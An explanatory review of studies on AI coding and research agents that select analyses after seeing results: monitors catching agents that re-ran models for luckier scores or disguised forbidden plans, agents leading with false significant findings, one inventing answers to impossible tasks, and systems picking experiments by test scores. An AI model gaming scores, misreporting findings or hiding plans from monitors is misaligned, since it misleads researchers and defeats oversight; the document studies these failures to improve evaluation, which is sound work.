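In August, Chen and colleagues banned picking the luckiest run and had AI monitors read the full record of each attempt, including the agent's reasoning. The monitors flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In 26 of these, the agent had re-run the same model hoping for a better score, which one agent described as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In the others, the agent had imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one flagged attempt, a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result.

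The 2.4% is a minimum, since it counts only what the monitors noticed, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to hide. Banning re-runs also would not remove most of the luck. If a team honestly submits 150 slightly different methods, the best score will still be too high, for the same reason that a coding agent that tries several analyses can report a false positive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this in their comparison with 28 human researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours that people had worked on, but it was the best of about 150 attempts, while the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. A fairer comparison would retrain both winners with new seeds and score them once on the withheld benchmark.

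The August study also includes a trial on a production-grade model. A Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent 60 hours training an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and raised its Petri audit score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the agent used the audit to choose among more than 50 solutions, so the audit was no longer a holdout and the 65% is probably somewhat too high.

This trial does not answer the failure on Sonnet 4 in April, because it tested a different claim. The agent wrote training data to reduce bad behaviour, whereas the April method was meant to get more out of a weak teacher's labels. Chen and colleagues do not connect the two. To test the April claim again, someone would have to take the method that scored 0.97, fix in advance how to question the model, and run the method once on Sonnet 4 with preference data that nobody had used for tuning.

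## Coding agents that choose the analysis after seeing the data

Anthropic's automated researchers worked towards a score that people had defined. Many researchers now give AI agents a looser task, handing over a dataset and asking what it shows. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, write and run code, and revise its approach based on the output. It can choose the outcome, the subgroup and the statistical model itself, usually after seeing the results of several options.

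A coding agent can try hundreds of analyses in one session, while a person may spend an afternoon on each. Whoever asked the question may read only the result at the top of the agent's report. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used coding agents. The paper then measures how often such agents find effects that don't exist.

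### Significant findings in data with no effects

Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 randomised trials of an imaginary employment programme. Each trial had 2,000 participants at four sites and nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and psychological distress, measured after 6 and 12 months. The simulation generated the outcomes independently of treatment, so every true effect was zero.

The researchers told each agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". They invited it to compare outcomes, follow-up points and groups of participants, and to decide which finding to lead with. They also asked it to discuss the alternatives and the finding's exploratory nature. A codebook described the general method, a regression of an outcome on the treatment, but the agent chose everything else.

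With a single planned test, about 5% of the trials would give a significant result.

| Agent | Reports that led with p ≤ .05 | Of these, share with a correction for multiple tests | Of these, share whose opening said the finding fails | Median number of tests the agent counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 97 of 99 | 58% | 1% | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88 of 100 | 100% | 18% | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74 of 100 | 100% | 65% | 342 |
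| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 of 97 | 96% | 54% | 378 |

An agent can get such rates without doing anything unusual. Nine outcomes measured at two times give 18 tests, and if the tests were independent, at least one would be significant by chance 60% of the time. Subgroups add many more tests. The rate was also high outside the simulated data. The researchers took data from three published experiments and shuffled the treatment labels or added an invented treatment, and Luna led with a significant result in 99 of 102 cases.

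The rates of 54% to 98% make the two Claude models look somewhat worse than they were. In more than half of their significant reports, these models stated in the opening that the finding fails, for example because it does not survive a correction. About 25% of all Opus reports and 26% of all Sonnet reports led with a false finding without such a warning, compared with 72% for Sol and 97% for Luna. Even the lowest of these rates is five times the rate for a planned test.

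### Why the agents' own corrections did not help

The Bonferroni correction, the simplest correction for multiple tests, multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. With 300 tests, a result needs a p-value below about .00017 to stay significant, so these corrections would have removed most of the false findings if the agents had acted on them. But no agent returned a corrected p-value as its main result. This was partly because the instructions required each agent to save a program that reran only its chosen test and output that test's p-value. Only 7% to 25% of the written reports with a significant finding gave the corrected p-value in the opening.

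Moving the corrected figure to the top would still not guarantee a 5% error rate, because the agents counted only the tests they had run, not those they might have run on different data. Gunsilius and colleagues illustrated this with data from a well-known 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who compared employment at 410 fast-food restaurants before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Sol found a positive effect with a p-value of .027, counted 26 tests and raised the p-value to .70. On random sets of 150 restaurants, it counted from 6 to 194 tests, and in at least a quarter of these reruns it chose an analysis that was not among the original 26. Across the reruns, the agents reported 129 different analyses. Correcting for all of them would raise the p-value to 1. Sol's original list was therefore too short for a valid correction, though even that correction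 left the finding statistically insignificant.

Whether a true effect remained statistically significant could also depend on whether the agent happened to correct for multiple tests. In 49 simulated trials with a real effect on employment, Sol chose the same analysis every time, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 of them and made no correction in the other nine.

### Rerunning the agent to measure its selection

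Gunsilius and colleagues propose using fresh copies of the agent to measure how strongly its choice depends on the result:

1. The agent analyses the full data and saves its chosen analysis as a program. Call its p-value t.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples, each with perhaps a tenth of the participants, and runs the saved program on each.
3. The researcher sorts the subsamples into a favourable group, where the program gives a p-value of t or less, and an unfavourable group with all the rest.
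4. Fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, analyse subsamples from both groups. They don't know what the original agent chose.
5. After each copy has committed to an analysis, the researcher shows it a description of the original one and asks whether the two match.

If the results had no influence on the choice, the copies should pick the original analysis equally often in both groups.

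The correction follows from Bayes' rule. When there is no effect, a valid p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so it falls at or below t with probability t. What matters here is how often that happens when the agent has chosen this analysis:

P(p ≤ t | chosen) = P(p ≤ t) × P(chosen | p ≤ t) / P(chosen) = t × λ

The selection multiplier λ is P(chosen | p ≤ t) / P(chosen), with both probabilities calculated under the null hypothesis. If an agent is twice as likely to choose an analysis when its p-value is .03 or less as it is overall, then λ = 2 for t = .03. Under the null, a p-value of .03 or less will appear in 6% of the cases where the agent reports this analysis, so the corrected p-value is .06.

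The reruns supply the numbers. Let a₁ be the share of copies that choose the analysis in the favourable group, and a₀ the share in the unfavourable group. With no effect, the two groups would make up t and 1 − t of all datasets, so

corrected p = t·a₁ / (t·a₁ + (1 − t)·a₀)

For the restaurants, Luna's original p-value was .0252. Its copies chose the same analysis in 143 of 1,135 favourable subsamples (12.6%) and 133 of 1,850 unfavourable ones (7.2%). These results give a multiplier of 1.72 and a corrected p-value of .043. Because the number of reruns was limited, the corrected value could be as high as .052, so the finding is no longer clearly significant.

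In the simulated trials, Luna's selection was much stronger, with a typical multiplier of 19. The correction reduced its false findings from 97 of 99 to 5 of 99. This is close to the intended 5%, though with so few trials the true rate could be as high as 11%. In 19 of the 99 trials, no copy chose the original analysis in either group, so the correction could not produce an estimate and counted the result as not significant. When the programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the corrected test detected the effect 49.5% of the time, compared with 78.8% for a test planned in advance.

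The simulation used 640 reruns for each trial, and the restaurant analysis used about 3,000. Paying for that many reruns makes most sense when nobody can collect the data again, as with a survey of restaurants in 1992. For a claim about an AI model, a researcher can usually spend less by writing or generating new questions and running the saved program on them once.

### A prompt rewritten after a failure

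The method assumes that the p-value would be valid if the agent had chosen the analysis in advance. It also assumes that the participants, or other units in the data, are independent, and that the agent selects analyses on small samples much as it does on the full data. If the agent selects differently on small samples, more reruns will give a more precise estimate of the wrong multiplier. The original analysis must also appear often enough in the reruns to be counted, which is doubtful for a very open prompt. Finally, the agent must describe its own work accurately, an assumption Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent".

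For a post hoc rescue, the most important assumption is that the prompt does not depend on the data. Suppose a researcher asks an agent whether the minimum wage affected employment, gets a null result, and then asks about full-time employees at restaurants of one chain. The method can replay the agent's response to the new prompt, but not the researcher's decision to write it. The more precisely the researcher specifies the new analysis, the less selection the method will detect.

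An experiment by Gunsilius and colleagues shows how large the error could be. They gave Luna 108 regressions about immigration and public support for welfare and told it to choose among them using one of three rules. On the full data, all three rules led to the same regression, with a p-value of .026. The last column comes from applying each rule mechanically to 20,000 subsamples.

| Rule given to the agent | Chosen in favourable group | Chosen in unfavourable group | Corrected p | Exact p |
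|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report one named regression, whatever the result | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | .026 | .026 |
| Report the most negative of the 108 results | 32 of 199 | 23 of 200 | .035 | .038 |
| Report the named regression if it is negative and significant; otherwise, report the most negative alternative | 198 of 200 | 9 of 200 | .366 | .350 |

The correction works well when the agent selects the regression. But a person could search the same menu, find the most negative regression and name it in the prompt. The agent would then choose it every time, so the multiplier would be exactly 1 and the p-value would stay at .026. If the person had searched by the rule in the last row, the p-value should have been about .35.

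### Instructions to confirm a hypothesis

In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each test 20 times whether immigration reduces support for social policy, using the same data on which 73 human teams had earlier tested this hypothesis. Telling the agents that they were researchers who believed the hypothesis did not clearly change their estimates or conclusions.

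Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's verdicts of "support" rose from 2 of 20 runs to 18, while Codex's rose only from 3 to 5. The estimates changed much less than Claude Code's verdicts. The share of estimates that were significant in the predicted direction rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for Claude Code and from 23.4% to 24.7% for Codex, and both increases were within the noise.

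Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change mainly to missing decision rules. Under the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans specified what would count as support (for example, four of six outcomes being negative and significant), compared with only 8 under the confirmatory prompt. Missing rules can't be the whole explanation, because the paper's figures imply that at least six of those eight runs still reached a verdict of support, whereas none of the 11 did under the neutral prompt. Only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule set in advance, so most of the rules Claude Code wrote seem to have played no part in the verdict. Such rules protect against a convenient conclusion only if someone checks the verdict against them.

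A related test shows why such experiments need a separate control for each change. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) included ten tasks that were impossible because data were missing. Claude Code recognised all ten when it had only the data and code. When it also had the published paper and an instruction to match its results, it recognised them 70% of the time and otherwise invented an answer. With the paper but no such instruction, its accuracy was 63.3%, so access to the published numbers, rather than the instruction, probably caused its errors. For Codex, the paper alone lowered accuracy to 90%, and adding the instruction lowered it further to 60%.

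### Agents that dropped their own claims

Agents with more freedom and more time have sometimes done the opposite of searching for a success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each, it had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper, which researchers who wrote the original then graded.

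One agent studied personas in language models. It planned to claim that trained traits carry over to behaviour outside the training, but dropped the claim after an early null result. Its new headline claim was overturned when it later compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget. The other agent looked for a way to detect changes in the data reaching a prediction model. It gave up each of its ideas as the tests failed and wrote a paper about the failure. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to make a claim more attractive. A rerun of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol also ended in a negative finding.

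This is encouraging about the agents' honesty, but the graders rejected both papers. The agents had abandoned their ideas after small tests that could easily have missed a real effect, and the second agent then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist. Its grader called this "a huge leap". The grader of the first paper thought its results came from "post hoc choices". The agents also had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had no answer, so a negative paper may have been the easiest way to finish. Three main runs are too few to show how typical this behaviour is.

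### Choosing experiments by their test scores

Some systems' design leads them to favour good results, whatever the user asks. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which run experiments and write papers about them. Both score their own candidate experiments to decide which to report.

To see what drove the choice, Luo and colleagues took five candidates whose training, validation and test results ranked them in the same order. They reversed the test results, so that the best candidate on training and validation data had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choice as before. Both systems instead tended to favour candidates with high test scores, even when the other results were weak. They had in effect used the test data as a validation set, though neither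 had trained on it.

Seeing previous scores affected The AI Scientist v2 in a similar way. When it chose benchmarks from a list covering five levels of difficulty, 18.0% of its choices came from the easiest level, about the share expected by chance. When the list also showed the best previous score on each benchmark, the share rose to 47.1%.

Readers of the finished papers would struggle to notice any of this. An AI auditor that saw only the paper detected such faults with 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. When it also saw the logs and code, its accuracy was 74%.

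### What the agent is asked for and what it can see

The prompt explains part of the difference between these results. In the simulated trials, the team needed a finding, so an agent that reported no effect would have failed at its task. The agents in the six-day projects needed a paper that could pass review, and that paper could still report a negative result. AI reviewers also repeatedly criticized weak claims, and the agents usually responded by claiming less.

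A blunter request does not always produce more selection. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked for the "most statistically compelling finding" in the restaurant data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to choose on that basis in 97% of its reruns, and its multiplier was 1.00. But it led with a significant result in 74 of the 100 simulated trials, where the request sounded more innocent. It may have recognised that the explicit request was asking for p-hacking. It also sometimes recognised the famous study behind the data, but disguising the data raised the multiplier only to 1.01.

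An agent can't choose an analysis for its p-value, or an experiment for its test score, if it hasn't seen that number. The developers of the two AI scientist systems could therefore withhold test scores until the agent has made its final choice. In a randomised trial, a researcher could shuffle the treatment labels, let the agent choose and save an analysis, and then run the saved analysis once with the real labels.

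No study has separated the effect of the prompt from the effect of the information the agent sees, and the studies also used different models. A new study could do this by running one agent on the 100 simulated trials under four conditions. Half the runs would use the original request, and half would ask whether the programme worked and state that "no effect" is a useful answer. Within each half, the agent would see either the real labels or shuffled ones while choosing the analysis. Shuffled labels should reduce false findings to about 5% under both requests, but they would also prevent the agent from noticing which outcome had really changed.
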